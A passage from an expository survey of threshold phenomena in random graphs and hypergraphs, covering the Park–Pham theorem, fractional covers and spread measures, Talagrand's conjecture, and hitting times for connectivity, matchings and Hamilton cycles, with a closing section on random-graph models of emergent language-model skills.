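Each round at least halves the maximum size of the remaining targets. After ⌊log₂ ℓ⌋ + 1 rounds, that maximum is below 1, so any fragment that remains is empty. If an empty fragment remains, the random set contains a complete target. If no fragment remains, every original target produced a large fragment in some round, and the large fragments from all the rounds form a cover of the original property, because each fragment is part of the target it came from.

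A cover must cost more than 1/2 at s, but the large fragments cost much less than this on average. Fragments of size t count as large in only one round, when the maximum size is at most 2t − 1. The average total cost is therefore at most

Σ C(2t − 1, t)/8^t = (√2 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.207.

By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average 0.207 exceeds 1/2 with probability at most 0.414. So with probability at least 58% the large fragments do not form a cover, and the random set contains a target.

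The logarithm comes from the number of rounds. For a perfect matching on a million vertices, ℓ is 500,000, and 19 rounds are enough. In the example with tribes, a round of density 8/k leaves about one tribe in 3,000 without a head. Each round reduces the number of unfinished tribes by a constant factor, so reaching zero takes a number of rounds proportional to log m. At least in this example, then, the rounds are needed to complete the structure and not just to make the proof work.

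A random set of fixed size still differs slightly from one that includes each element independently. Bell makes the difference negligible by adding a huge number of dummy elements that belong to no target. Bell also shows how to reach probabilities other than 1/2. Repeating any round in which the large fragments have too much total weight gives a probability above 1 − ε at 48s log₂(ℓ/ε).

The idea of sampling in rounds came from a 2019 breakthrough on the sunflower conjecture, a problem about large families of sets that seemed unrelated to random graphs. Frankston, Kahn and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholds versus fractional expectation-thresholds*, used this sampling to prove a weaker version of the Kahn–Kalai conjecture with fractional covers. They counted the union of W with the whole of S and had to treat some exceptional cases separately. Park and Pham removed those cases by counting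 the union of W with the fragment instead.

The proof also relies on being able to put any sets on the list. Even for a graph property, the fragments depend on the random choices and have no particular symmetry. So the argument doesn't show that the list can consist of all the copies of one subgraph, the list usually used in hand calculations.

### Shamir's problem and spanning trees

Two old problems about where thresholds lie motivated the conjecture. Eli Shamir posed one of them around 1980, when he asked when a random hypergraph contains a perfect matching. If each edge has r vertices, a perfect matching is a set of n/r edges that together contain every vertex exactly once. As with graphs, isolated vertices give the threshold a lower bound of order (log n)/n^(r−1). Anders Johansson, Jeff Kahn and Van Vu proved in 2008 that the threshold has this order. *Large-scale structures in random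 graphs* (2017) outlines their method, which starts with all possible edges and deletes them at random, using entropy to show that no deletion destroys too many matchings.

The Park–Pham theorem gives the same answer much faster. For fixed r, q is of order 1/n^(r−1) and ℓ is n/r, so p_c is at most of order (log n)/n^(r−1).

These orders of magnitude can be misleading for hypergraphs of ordinary size. The table below compares the density at which the expected number of perfect matchings passes 1/2 with the density at which isolated vertices disappear.

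| Vertices per edge | Expected count passes 1/2 | Isolated vertices disappear | Second density is higher when n exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | e/n | (ln n)/n | 15 |
| 3 | 2e²/n² | 2(ln n)/n² | about 1,600 |
| 4 | 6e³/n³ | 6(ln n)/n³ | about 530 million |

With four vertices per edge and n = 10,000, the expected-count bound is more than twice the density at which isolated vertices disappear. Isolated vertices are therefore not the main obstacle at this size, although the logarithm determines the order of the threshold as n tends to infinity.

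The other problem concerns spanning trees, which are trees that contain every vertex. Suppose we fix a tree on n vertices in which no vertex has more than Δ edges, where Δ is a constant. In the mid-1990s Kahn suggested that the threshold for containing it is of order (log n)/n. Noga Alon, Michael Krivelevich and Benny Sudakov showed that a density of order 1/n is enough if the tree may leave out a small fixed fraction of the vertices. Including the remaining vertices was much harder. In 2017 the best bound was of order (log n)⁵/n, which is about 0.5 for a million vertices, compared with 0.000014 for (log n)/n.

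Richard Montgomery then proved the conjectured order with a long argument specific to trees. The same order follows from the Park–Pham theorem in a few lines, because Kahn and Kalai had already noted that q is at most of order Δ/n, and ℓ is n − 1. Montgomery's theorem also shows that the random graph contains all such trees at the same time, which the Park–Pham theorem doesn't give because it deals with one tree at a time.

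These short derivations need an upper bound on q. A single low-weight cover is enough to show that q is large, but showing that q is small requires ruling out every such cover. Tran (2026), in *Fractional expectation thresholds and the "second" Kahn–Kalai conjecture*, describes this as often the main difficulty in applying the theorem. Counting therefore locates the threshold to within a logarithmic factor, though the counting may be hard.

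Quanta Magazine reports that no general rule determines how much of the logarithmic factor a property needs. A triangle factor, which divides all the vertices into separate triangles, needs only the cube root of the logarithm. At p = n^(−2/3), the order of q, each vertex belongs to about half a triangle on average. For every vertex to be in at least one triangle, that average has to rise to about ln n. The average is proportional to p³, so p has to rise only by a factor of order (log n)^(1/3). Johansson, Kahn and Vu proved that this increase is enough for a triangle factor.

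The square of a Hamiltonian cycle is a cycle through every vertex with extra edges joining the vertices two steps apart. Its threshold is of order 1/√n, with no logarithmic factor. With a million vertices and p = 1/√n, each vertex has about 1,000 neighbours and belongs to about 500 triangles, so isolated vertices and similar local gaps disappeared at much smaller values of p.

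## How do the competing estimates of a threshold compare?

Michel Talagrand proposed a variant of q that makes it much easier to find the upper bound on q needed to apply the Park–Pham theorem. The variant allows the sets in a cover to carry fractional weights, so a single well-chosen random structure can rule out all covers with small expected weight.

### Covers with fractional weights

A fractional cover gives each set S of possible edges a weight λ_S ≥ 0. In every graph with the property, the weights of the sets it contains must add up to at least 1. The cost at p is

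cost = Σ λ_S p^|S|,

which is the average total weight of the sets that G(n,p) contains. The fractional expectation threshold, q_f, is the largest p at which some fractional cover costs at most 1/2.

An ordinary cover is a fractional cover whose weights are all 0 or 1, so q ≤ q_f. Whenever G(n,p) has the property, it contains sets with a total weight of at least 1, so the probability of the property is at most the cost. Therefore

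q ≤ q_f ≤ p_c.

Fractional weights can give a much better lower bound than an obvious list. For the majority property with N = 10,000, the list of all sets of 5,001 edges shows only that p_c is at least 0.25. Suppose we instead give every set of 118 edges the same weight, 1/C(5001,118). A graph with more than half of the possible edges contains at least C(5001,118) of these sets, so their weights add up to at least 1. The expected total weight of the sets in the random graph reaches 1/2 at p ≈ 0.494, so p_c is at least about 0.494, close to its true value of 0.5.

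### Spread measures

Finding the cheapest fractional cover at a given p is a linear program, meaning that we minimise a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. Every linear program has a dual, a maximisation problem with the same optimal value. The dual here gives each minimal structure I a mass y_I ≥ 0 and maximises the total mass, subject to

Σ y_I ≤ p^|S| for every set S,

where the sum runs over the structures that contain S.

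At p = q_f, the minimum value of a fractional cover is exactly 1/2, so the largest possible total mass is also 1/2. Doubling the masses that reach this total turns them into probabilities. A minimal structure drawn with these probabilities contains any given non-empty set S with probability at most 2q_f^|S|, which is at most (2q_f)^|S|. A probability measure is a-spread if a structure drawn from it contains any given set of k edges with probability at most a^k. Every property therefore has a 2q_f-spread measure.

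The argument also works in the other direction. Suppose I is an a-spread random structure. At p = a, every fractional cover has cost at least Σ λ_S P(I contains S), the average total weight of the sets inside I. This is at least 1 because I has the property, so no fractional cover has cost 1/2 or less at p = a, and q_f is below a. The smallest possible a is therefore between q_f and 2q_f.

For perfect matchings, we can use a uniformly random perfect matching on n vertices. A set of k edges that share no vertices leaves n − 2k vertices to match, so the random matching contains the set with probability

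1/[(n − 1)(n − 3)…(n − 2k + 1)].

The probability is 0 if two of the edges share a vertex. With a thousand vertices, the matching contains a given edge with probability 1/999 and two given disjoint edges with probability 1/(999 × 997). Each additional edge contributes a smaller factor to the denominator, so the condition is hardest to satisfy when the set is an entire perfect matching. Stirling's formula shows that the probability of containing a given perfect matching is below (e/n)^(n/2), so the random matching is e/n-spread and q_f ≤ e/n.

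In the previous section, the expected number of perfect matchings gave a lower bound on q just below e/n. With a thousand vertices, the two bounds differ by about 0.2%, so q and q_f are nearly equal. Therefore, no cover of any kind can account for the isolated vertices that raise p_c to 2.7 times e/n.

### From sunflowers to the fractional theorem

A sunflower is a collection of sets in which every two have exactly the same elements in common. Erdős and Rado proved in 1960 that any family of more than k!(r − 1)^k sets with k elements each contains a sunflower of r sets. They conjectured that C^k sets are enough, where C depends only on r. Progress was slow until 2019, when Ryan Alweiss, Shachar Lovett, Kewen Wu and Jiapeng Zhang reduced the factor k!, which grows like (k/e)^k, to roughly (log k)^k for fixed r.

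Their proof turns the problem into one about thresholds. Take a family of more than κ^k sets, and suppose first that some non-empty set Z belongs to more than a fraction κ^(−|Z|) of them. Removing Z from each of those sets leaves more than κ^(k−|Z|) smaller sets, and we can start again with them. Adding Z back to a sunflower among the smaller sets gives a sunflower in the original family.

If no such Z exists, a uniformly random member of the family is 1/κ-spread. We put each element into one of r groups at random, so that each group is a random set of density 1/r. If κ is large enough, each group contains a member of the family with probability above 1 − 1/r, so with positive probability all r groups do. These r members are pairwise disjoint, so they form a sunflower.

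With Bell's explicit constants from the previous section, κ = 48r log₂(rk) is large enough. For sunflowers of three sets with k = 1,000,000, this gives a bound of about 3,100^k, compared with about 736,000^k from Erdős and Rado. The Erdős–Rado bound is better for k below about 2,500.

Frankston and colleagues applied the same method to thresholds in general. By duality, every property has a 2q_f-spread measure on its minimal structures. They then showed that a random set whose density is a constant times q_f log ℓ probably contains one of these structures, where ℓ is again the size of the largest. Spread makes each round of sampling work. Let W be the random set and S a structure, and pick some structure S′ inside their union. W can leave most of every available structure unfinished only if S and S′ share many elements, and spread limits how many structures S overlap so heavily with S′. The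 resulting theorem is

p_c ≤ K × q_f × log ℓ

for some constant K.

The Park–Pham theorem is formally stronger because q is at most q_f. In applications, the fractional theorem is often just as good, since the usual way to bound q from above is to construct a spread measure. For example, *Almost All 3-uniform Hypergraphs are Class 1* (2026), which concerns colouring the edges of hypergraphs, generates random structures with an algorithm and then bounds their spread.

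### Is q_f ever much larger than q?

Talagrand conjectured in 2010 that q_f is at most a constant times q for every monotone property. If he is right, the fractional theorem implies the Park–Pham theorem. Fischer and Person credit Bobby DeMarco and Jeff Kahn with the first work on special cases after Talagrand.

The Park–Pham theorem limits the ratio q_f/q to a constant times log ℓ, because q_f is at most p_c. Later work improved this bound by rounding, which turns a fractional cover into an ordinary one without lowering p much. *Note on a conjecture of Talagrand* (Dubroff, Kahn and Park, 2024) shows that p falls by a constant factor if the fractional cover uses only sets of bounded size. Huy Tuan Pham independently found that the factor is of order log t for sets of at most t elements. Combining his result with a sampling argument by Fischer and Person gave a bound on q_f/q of order log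 log N for all properties.

*A dimension-free comparison between expectation thresholds and fractional expectation thresholds* (Park, 2026) replaced N with 1/q. The proof uses another theorem of Pham, which applies when a property has no cover of cost at most 1/2 at q. However we divide one unit of mass among the elements of each structure, a random set of density 16sq has probability at least 1/3 of containing at least 1 − 2^(−s) of the mass of some structure. If we divide the mass equally and 2^s exceeds ℓ, the random set must then contain the entire structure. That choice of s recovers the logarithm in the Park–Pham theorem.

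Park needs a much smaller s. The fractional cover determines the masses, with more mass on elements that belong to heavily weighted sets. A random set that contains nearly all of this mass must nearly contain many of the cover's sets, which is unlikely if the expected total weight of the cover's sets inside a random set is small. "Nearly" has to mean all but a fraction of about 1/log(1/p), which requires s to be only of order log log(1/p).

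Less than two weeks later, Fang and Wang (2026), in *A Log-Star Comparison Between Expectation Threshold and Fractional Expectation Threshold*, proved that

q_f ≤ 64 × log₂*(N + 2) × q.

Here log₂* x is the number of times we must apply the base-2 logarithm to x to reach 1 or less. OpenAI then released a proof of Talagrand's full conjecture on 6 October 2026, in the paper "Integral and fractional expectation thresholds are equivalent". The paper is dated 23 September, two days before Fang and Wang posted their first version.

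The table gives the size of each factor, without its constant, for perfect matchings on a million vertices.

| Result | Bound on q_f/q, up to a constant | Value of the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Park and Pham | log ℓ | 13.1 |
| Pham with Fischer and Person | log log N | 3.3 |
| Park | log log(1/q) | 2.6 |
| Fang and Wang | log₂* N | 5 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 |

The iterated logarithm grows so slowly that it stays at 5 until N passes 2^65,536, but here it is larger than the log log factors it improves on. With its constant, Fang and Wang's bound on the ratio is 320, whereas Bell's version of the Park–Pham theorem already limits it to about 160. A refinement in Fang and Wang's appendix, q_f ≤ 9 × log₂*(ℓ) × q, lowers the limit to 45. The true ratio for perfect matchings is almost exactly 1.

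Talagrand's conjecture also settles a question about unions of sets. Suppose a random set of density p belongs to a family A with probability above 1/2. Chen Li proved in September 2026 that the sets not contained in the union of any two members of A have a fractional cover of cost at most 1/2 at density p/2. Rounding this fractional cover gives an ordinary cover at a density lower by only a constant factor. Fang and Wang point out that rounding was the only step missing from a proof of Talagrand's discrete convexity conjecture, the conjecture that such a cover exists.

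### One step of rounding

The obvious way to round a fractional cover is to pick sets at random, with probabilities roughly proportional to their weights. There may be as many as 2^N structures to cover, so to make it likely that none is missed, we have to multiply the weights by about N, which multiplies the cost by the same factor.

If the sets are large, replacing a fractional cover with an ordinary one requires only a small reduction in p. In the majority example, picking sets of 440 edges at random gives an ordinary cover with cost at most 1/2 at p = 0.477, compared with p = 0.494 for the fractional cover. If the cover consists of single edges, however, p has to fall by a factor of about N.

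Fang and Wang avoid this by first adding some sets to the ordinary list, chosen so that the structures still uncovered have a much cheaper fractional cover. Let r and s = r + δ be two densities, and let λ be the cheapest fractional cover at r, with cost Z. Let η be a fractional cover with cost at most B < 1 at the higher density s. For any set U, let A(U) be the part of Z that comes from sets containing U. Then some non-empty U satisfies

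δ^|U| ≤ B × A(U)/Z.

The left-hand side is the amount U adds to the ordinary list's total at density δ. Once on the list, U covers every structure that contains it. The sets containing U lie only inside those structures, so we can drop them from λ, and Z falls by at least A(U). The amount U adds to the total is therefore at most B times the proportional fall in Z.

To show that U exists, we multiply the two covers by giving each union S ∪ T the weight λ_S η_T. A structure contains S ∪ T exactly when it contains both S and T, so the weights of the unions inside it add up to the product of two totals, each at least 1. The product is therefore also a fractional cover, and its value at r is at least Z because λ has the smallest value there of any fractional cover.

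Let b be the cost of η at r, which is below 1. If S and T never overlapped, the product would cost only Zb, which is less than Z. So the sets in the two covers must overlap a good deal. Each overlap multiplies the corresponding term by r^(−|S ∩ T|), which we can expand as

r^(−|S ∩ T|) = Σ ((1 − r)/r)^|U|,

where U runs over all subsets of S ∩ T. Let R be the largest value of A(U)/δ^|U| over non-empty sets U. Replacing each A(U) with Rδ^|U| and adding everything up gives

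Z ≤ Zb + R(B − b).

Since B is below 1, R must be at least Z/B, and the set U with the largest ratio satisfies the claim.

Each repetition of this step adds new sets with total cost β and lowers the fractional cost from z to ze^(1 − β/z). A fractional cover with cost 1/2 at p has cost at most 1/64 at p/32. Adding sets with total cost 1/16 reduces this to about 0.0008, adding another 1/32 reduces it to about 8 × 10^(−21), and adding a further 1/64 reduces it to about e^(−2 × 10^18). Within log₂*(N + 2) rounds, the fractional cost is far enough below 1/N for random selection to complete the construction. Every round also lowers the density by δ, so the number of rounds determines the loss in p.

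Fang and Wang suggested adapting the method of Alweiss and colleagues. GPT-6, an OpenAI model, developed the proof under their guidance, and they checked it.

### Counting only subgraphs

Kahn and Kalai originally wanted to know whether covers made of all the copies of one subgraph are enough to locate a threshold. This question is now known as the "second" Kahn–Kalai conjecture, and Talagrand's conjecture does not imply that such covers are enough.

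Let H be a graph with at most n vertices, which may grow with n. Let p_E be the smallest p at which every subgraph of H, including H itself, has an expected count of at least 1/2 in G(n,p). The copies of any one subgraph form a cover, so p_E ≤ q. The conjecture states that the critical probability for containing H satisfies

p_c ≤ K × p_E × log(2e(H)),

where e(H) is the number of edges in H and K is a constant.

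Spread measures turn this into a counting problem about H. Choose a uniformly random copy of H in the complete graph, and let J be the graph formed by some given edges. The probability that the copy contains those edges is

(number of copies of J in H)/(number of copies of J in the complete graph).

The copy is a-spread only if H contains no more copies of any J than G(n,a) does on average. Dubroff, Kahn and Park conjectured that this condition always holds when a is a constant times p_E. If the conjecture is true, p_E, q and q_f agree up to a constant factor, and the second Kahn–Kalai conjecture follows from the fractional theorem.

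In *On the "second" Kahn–Kalai Conjecture* (2025), Dubroff, Kahn and Park proved the counting bound with an extra factor of log² n. The fractional theorem adds another factor of log n, so p_c is at most of order p_E log³ n. Tran notes that specialists had previously considered the conjecture wide open even with the logarithm replaced by any factor growing more slowly than every power of n.

In September 2026 Tran reduced the extra factor to a single logarithm, which gives p_c ≤ K × p_E × log²(2e(H)). Let p_1 be the density at which every subgraph of H has an expected count of at least 1. This density is at most 2p_E. Let a = 64e × p_1, or about 174p_1. The random copy of H is a-spread if each subgraph with k edges appears in it with probability at most a^k. If the copy is not a-spread, Tran calls the subgraph with the largest ratio of probability to a^k the core.

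The core is small compared with H. If H has m edges and the core has t, the copy contains a given copy of the core with probability at most C(m,t) p_1^t, which can exceed a^t only if t is below m/64. Given that the copy contains a particular core, its remaining edges are a-spread, because if some set of them were still too likely, adding that set to the core would give an even larger ratio.

If the core is not a-spread, we take its core, and so on. For a graph with a million edges, we can take at most three cores, because a fourth would have less than one edge. These cores split H into at most four blocks, each a-spread given the smaller cores. There are at most 4^k ways to assign k given edges to the blocks, and each has probability at most a^k, so the copy of H is 4a-spread. In general, the number of blocks is at most of order log e(H), which accounts for the extra logarithm.

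Tran removed that logarithm for all trees, including those with vertices of very high degree, and for graphs in which every vertex has the same number of edges. The second Kahn–Kalai conjecture therefore holds for both classes. OpenAI's October release also has an entry on the conjecture, listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* as "The second Kahn–Kalai conjecture with an edge-count bound". The title suggests the form above, with the logarithm of e(H), which can be much smaller than log n when H has few edges.

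According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an internal model produced the results in the release, using on average about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In *How OpenAI Beat Math*, Palazzolo counts 722 papers. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 problems out of about 4,000 that OpenAI gave the model, and report that 42% come with a complete Lean proof. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Fang and Wang regard Talagrand's conjecture as settled and keep their own paper online only as a historical record.

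## Why do global properties wait for the last local obstacle?

For perfect matchings, the gap between the expected-count bound and the true threshold comes from isolated vertices, which have no edges. A graph with an isolated vertex cannot be connected either, and in a random graph, isolated vertices are almost the only obstacle to connectivity. Counting them therefore gives the whole curve f(p) for connectivity, including its location and width.

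### The connectivity curve

A given vertex is isolated with probability (1 − p)^(n−1). If p = (ln n + c)/n for a fixed number c, this is about e^(−c)/n, so the average number of isolated vertices is about e^(−c).

Any k given vertices are all isolated with probability about (e^(−c)/n)^k, because very few of the possible edges at one of them lead to another. The expected number of sets of k isolated vertices is therefore about e^(−ck)/k!. For every k, this matches a Poisson distribution with mean e^(−c), so the number of isolated vertices approximately follows that distribution. The probability that there are none tends to

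exp(−e^(−c)).

A graph without isolated vertices is still disconnected if it has another small component, such as two vertices joined only to each other. The expected number of these pairs is about e^(−2c)(ln n)/(2n). With a million vertices and c = 0, that is about 0.000007, while the expected number of isolated vertices is about 1. For small components, each additional vertex multiplies the expected number by a factor of order (ln n)/n. Markbreit shows that the expected number of components with 2 to n/2 vertices tends to 0. The probability that the graph is connected therefore has the same limit as the probability that it has no isolated vertices, exp(−e^(−c)).

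This limit is 1% at c ≈ −1.53, 50% at c ≈ 0.37 and 99% at c ≈ 4.60. The average degree is about ln n + c, so it has to rise by about 6.1 for the probability to go from 1% to 99%, whatever the size of the graph.

| Vertices | Average degree at 1% | At 50% | At 99% | Rise in p from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.4 | 7.3 | 11.5 | 2.1-fold |
| 1,000,000 | 12.3 | 14.2 | 18.4 | 1.5-fold |
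| 10^9 | 19.2 | 21.1 | 25.3 | 1.32-fold |
| 10^12 | 26.1 | 28.0 | 32.2 | 1.23-fold |

The window is about 6.1/n wide and p_c is about (ln n)/n, so the threshold is sharp. But ln n grows so slowly that the window is wide relative to p_c for any graph of realistic size. The graph would need about 10^27 vertices for a 10% rise in p to cross the window, and about 10^267 for a 1% rise. Containing a clique on ten vertices has a coarse threshold, but a 15% rise in p is enough to cross its window. Connectivity has a wider relative window, despite its sharp threshold, until the graph has about 10^19 vertices.

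The number of triangles also approximately follows a Poisson distribution, but the triangle threshold is coarse. In both cases, the average number must change 458-fold to take the probability from 1% to 99%. For triangles, this requires the 7.7-fold rise in p found earlier. The average number of isolated vertices falls exponentially with the average degree, so adding ln 458, or about 6.1, to the average degree is enough.

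### Collecting coupons

The same formula applies to a collector who gets one of n different coupons at random with each purchase. After n(ln n + c) purchases, the number of missing coupons is approximately Poisson with mean e^(−c). Each edge has two ends, so adding an edge is like making two purchases, and (n/2)(ln n + c) edges correspond to n(ln n + c) purchases.

Most of the edges are added while waiting for the last small fraction of vertices to be connected to anything. In a graph with a million vertices, half the vertices have an edge after about 350,000 edges have been added, but the last isolated vertex typically gets one only after about seven million. When one isolated vertex is left, each new edge reaches it with probability about two in a million, so it takes another 500,000 edges on average, as many as it takes for the giant component to appear.

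If the logarithm comes from this kind of waiting, giving a builder some control over where the edges go should remove it. *Between the Semi-Random Process and G(n,p)* studies such a process. Each round draws a random vertex and s random candidates, and the builder chooses which candidate to join to the vertex. When s = 1, the builder has no choice and the edges are random. Connectivity, perfect matchings and Hamilton cycles (cycles through every vertex) each take on the order of n + (n log n)/s rounds. Once s reaches order log n, this is only order n, because the builder can target the remaining obstacles often enough.

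### When one edge does both

In the limit, connectivity and the absence of isolated vertices have the same probability at every c. Béla Bollobás and Andrew Thomason proved a stronger result in 1985. In a single run of the edge-by-edge process, the edge that removes the last isolated vertex also makes the graph connected, with high probability. If n is even, the same edge also creates a perfect matching, again with high probability. This holds even though the hitting time of a property, the step at which it first holds, varies between runs. With a million vertices, the hitting time for connectivity is below 6.1 million in about 1% of runs and above 9.2 million in another 1%.

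The connectivity proof in Markbreit's notes compares two moments in the process, when the average degree is about ln n − ln ln n and ln n + ln ln n. For a million vertices, these come after about 5.6 million and 8.2 million edges. At the earlier moment there are some isolated vertices, about 14 on average in this example, and with high probability all the other vertices form one component. By the later moment, with high probability, no isolated vertices remain.

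Between these moments, the result could fail only if a new edge joined two of the isolated vertices to each other. About 100 of the 500 billion possible edges do this, and the chance that the 2.6 million new edges include one of them is about 0.05%. So each isolated vertex almost certainly joins the main component directly, and the graph becomes connected when the last one does.

Perfect matchings need more care because, for example, two vertices cannot both be matched if their only neighbour is the same third vertex. Markbreit's notes show that, near the threshold, any two vertices of unusually low degree are at least five steps apart with high probability. We can therefore match each of them with a neighbour without conflict. The rest of the graph is so well connected that it has a perfect matching by William Tutte's theorem. The theorem states that a graph has a perfect matching exactly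 when removing any set S of vertices leaves at most |S| components with an odd number of vertices.

Bollobás and Thomason's result on connectivity extends to higher degrees. For any fixed k, with high probability, the edge that gives every vertex at least k neighbours also makes the graph k-connected, meaning that removing any k − 1 vertices leaves the graph connected.

### Hamilton cycles

Every vertex on a Hamilton cycle uses two edges, so a vertex with only one edge rules out such a cycle. Near the threshold, a vertex is about ln n times as likely to have one edge as none, so vertices with fewer than two edges usually remain after the last isolated vertex has gained an edge. János Komlós and Endre Szemerédi found that with (n/2)(ln n + ln ln n + c) edges, the probability of a Hamilton cycle tends to exp(−e^(−c)), a limit quoted in León and Liu (2026), *Hitting time for loose Hamilton cycles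 in the random hypergraph process*. For a million vertices, the probability reaches 1/2 at an average degree of about 17.1, compared with 14.2 for connectivity.

Bollobás, and independently Miklós Ajtai, Komlós and Szemerédi, proved the corresponding hitting-time theorem. With high probability, the edge that brings every vertex to degree 2 or more also creates a Hamilton cycle.

The main tool is a method Lajos Pósa introduced in 1976 to find the order of the threshold. Suppose a longest path in the graph has vertices v_0, v_1, …, v_h, in that order. Every neighbour of v_h is on the path, since otherwise we could extend the path. If v_h is joined to v_i, we can add that edge and remove the edge between v_i and v_(i+1). This step, called a rotation, gives another path on the same vertices that ends at v_(i+1).

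Let R be the set of all vertices that can become the end of the path through repeated rotations, with v_0 fixed. Pósa proved that any neighbour of R outside R was next to a member of R on the original path. Each member of R is next to at most two vertices on that path, and v_h is next to only one, so R has fewer than 2|R| neighbours outside itself. If every set of at most m vertices has at least twice as many neighbours outside the set as it has members, then R contains more than m vertices.

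We can also fix any of these ends and rotate the other one. *The threshold probability for long cycles* (2014) explains that this gives at least (m + 1)²/2 pairs of vertices that are the two ends of some longest path. Adding an edge between such a pair turns the path into a cycle. If the cycle misses some vertices and the graph is connected, an edge leads from the cycle to one of them, and opening the cycle where that edge meets it gives a longer path. Each added edge therefore either completes a Hamilton cycle or makes the longest path longer, and the path can grow at most n times.

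If m is a fixed fraction of n, these pairs are a fixed fraction of all pairs, so random edges keep hitting them. *Fast construction on a restricted budget* (2022) shows that adding a constant times n random edges is then enough. For large n, these added edges are far fewer than the (n/2) ln n already present, so the argument locates the threshold. But the hitting-time theorem allows no extra edges. Proofs of this kind therefore start from a sparse part of the graph that already has the required expansion and take the helpful edges from the rest of the graph. *Hamiltonicity in random graphs is born resilient* (2017) uses this approach to prove a related result.

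The local obstacle comes from the condition that every small set of vertices has at least twice as many neighbours as members. For a single vertex, this means having at least two neighbours. Once every vertex has two, the other small sets also satisfy the condition with high probability, because the few vertices of low degree are far apart.

In *Hitting time for Hamilton cycles in pseudorandom graphs*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this separation more directly. They start with a network in which every vertex has d edges and add its edges in random order. Their theorem requires every eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix except the largest to be at most d/C in absolute value, for a large constant C, which forces the edges to be spread evenly. As soon as every vertex has at least two added edges, they delete each low-degree vertex and put an artificial edge between two of its neighbours.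 They then find a Hamilton cycle that uses every artificial edge, and replace each of these edges with the path through the deleted vertex.

### Matchings in hypergraphs

For hypergraphs whose edges have r ≥ 3 vertices, isolated vertices again seemed the natural obstacle to a perfect matching, but Tutte's theorem has no known counterpart there. In 2008, Johansson, Kahn and Vu showed only that the threshold has the expected order of magnitude. Kahn later proved that (n/r) ln n edges are enough, up to a factor tending to 1. *Hitting times for Shamir's Problem* (Kahn, 2020) then completed the proof of the exact result that, with high probability, a perfect matching exists as soon as the last isolated vertex disappears.

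Kahn's proof runs the process backwards from the complete hypergraph, deleting edges at random and keeping track of the number of perfect matchings. If m edges remain, each matching uses n/r of them, so deleting a random edge destroys a fraction n/(rm) of the matchings on average. Most of the work is to show that no edge belongs to far more than its share of the matchings, since deleting such an edge could destroy most of them at once. When the last isolated vertex disappears, the number of perfect matchings is at least about

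(e^(−(r−1)) ln n)^(n/r),

up to a factor of e^(o(n)). For r = 3 and about a million vertices, this expression is roughly 10^90,000. For r = 4, it exceeds 1 only above the 530 million or so vertices at which isolated vertices become the main obstacle, so in much smaller hypergraphs a perfect matching is unlikely to appear this early.

León and Liu proved a similar theorem in October 2026 for loose Hamilton cycles, in which each edge has three vertices and shares exactly one with the next edge. Half of the vertices are in only one edge of the cycle, so a vertex of degree 1 is no obstacle. For even n, with high probability, the cycle appears as soon as the last isolated vertex disappears, whereas an ordinary Hamilton cycle needs every vertex to have degree at least 2. A language model helped extend the result to larger edges and formalised it in Lean.

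### From hypergraphs to cliques

A clique factor is like a triangle factor, but with cliques of r vertices in place of triangles. The local obstacle is a vertex that belongs to no r-clique. Replacing each edge of a hypergraph with a clique on the same vertices turns a perfect matching into a clique factor, so one can try to deduce the theorem about clique factors from the one about perfect matchings. This is difficult because two cliques in a random graph can share an edge, so they are not independent.

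Oliver Riordan and Annika Heckel found a coupling that deals with this for a fixed p. It builds a random graph and a random hypergraph together so that, with high probability, every hypergraph edge has a clique on the same vertices in the graph. The hypergraph's edges need only be slightly rarer than the graph's cliques. The coupling gave the sharp threshold for clique factors, but Kahn thought the approach was unlikely to give the hitting time. The graph has extra cliques with no matching edge in the hypergraph, and one of these might cover the graph's last uncovered vertex too early.

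Heckel, Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) overcame this problem in *The hitting time of clique factors* by showing that, with high probability, no extra clique contains a vertex of low degree in the hypergraph. Only low-degree vertices could be among the last to be covered, so the extra cliques do not change the hitting time. After dealing with a small number of overlapping cliques that appear in the wrong order, they transferred Kahn's theorem to show that, with high probability, a clique factor exists as soon as every vertex belongs to an r-clique.

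Burghart, Kaufmann and colleagues extended the theorem to copies of many other graphs in *The hitting time of nice factors* (2024), including complete bipartite graphs with at least three vertices on each side. The conjectured general form covers every strictly 1-balanced graph. A graph is strictly 1-balanced if its number of edges divided by one less than its number of vertices is larger than the same ratio for any smaller part of the graph. According to *Exponential tails for factors and the chromatic number of random graphs* (2026), the sharp threshold is now known for all of these graphs.

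### Where the pattern fails

A bottleneck can delay connectivity until long after the last isolated vertex disappears. *Graphon hitting times* (Gacitúa Fuentes, Kiwi and Pavez-Signé, 2026) gives the example of two cliques joined by a single edge. Suppose each clique has 1,000 vertices and we reveal the 999,001 edges in random order. The last isolated vertex typically disappears after about 8,000 edges, but the edge between the cliques appears after about 500,000 on average.

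Unequal connection probabilities alone do not cause this problem. Gacitúa Fuentes and colleagues also consider graphs in which each vertex has a random type, and the types of two vertices determine how likely they are to be joined. When they reveal the edges of such a graph in random order, the revealed graph becomes connected, with high probability, at the moment its last isolated vertex gains an edge. This holds if the types do not split into groups with no connections between them and types with very low expected degree are sufficiently rare.

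Other structures appear only long after every local obstacle has gone. One example, in a hypergraph with three vertices per edge, is a cycle through every vertex in which each edge shares two vertices with the next. León and Liu cite a theorem of Bhargav Narayanan and Mathias Schacht that the sharp threshold for this cycle is at edge probability p = e/n. At that threshold, with a million vertices, each vertex is in more than a million edges. The cycle is absent below e/n because the expected number of such cycles, roughly (np/e)^n, is tiny.

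A giant component can form while many vertices are still isolated. In a random graph with a million vertices, about 250,000 are still isolated when the giant component reaches half the graph. Reaching that size also doesn't depend on removing one last obstacle. If the largest component is one vertex short of half the graph, any edge from it to the rest of the graph will bring it to at least half, and about half of all missing edges do this. By contrast, if one isolated vertex is all that keeps a graph of the same size from being connected, only about two in every million missing edges will connect it.

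## How do random-graph models predict sudden language-model capabilities?

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. Its predictions improve smoothly as the model gets larger and trains on more text. But some abilities, which researchers call emergent, seem to be missing from smaller models and present in larger ones. One explanation uses a skill graph, whose vertices include the skills a model might learn.

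1. What a model can learn consists of separate skills or facts, which are the vertices of a graph.
2. Training adds links between them more or less at random.
3. A model can do a task only if the skills the task needs are linked, directly or through other skills.
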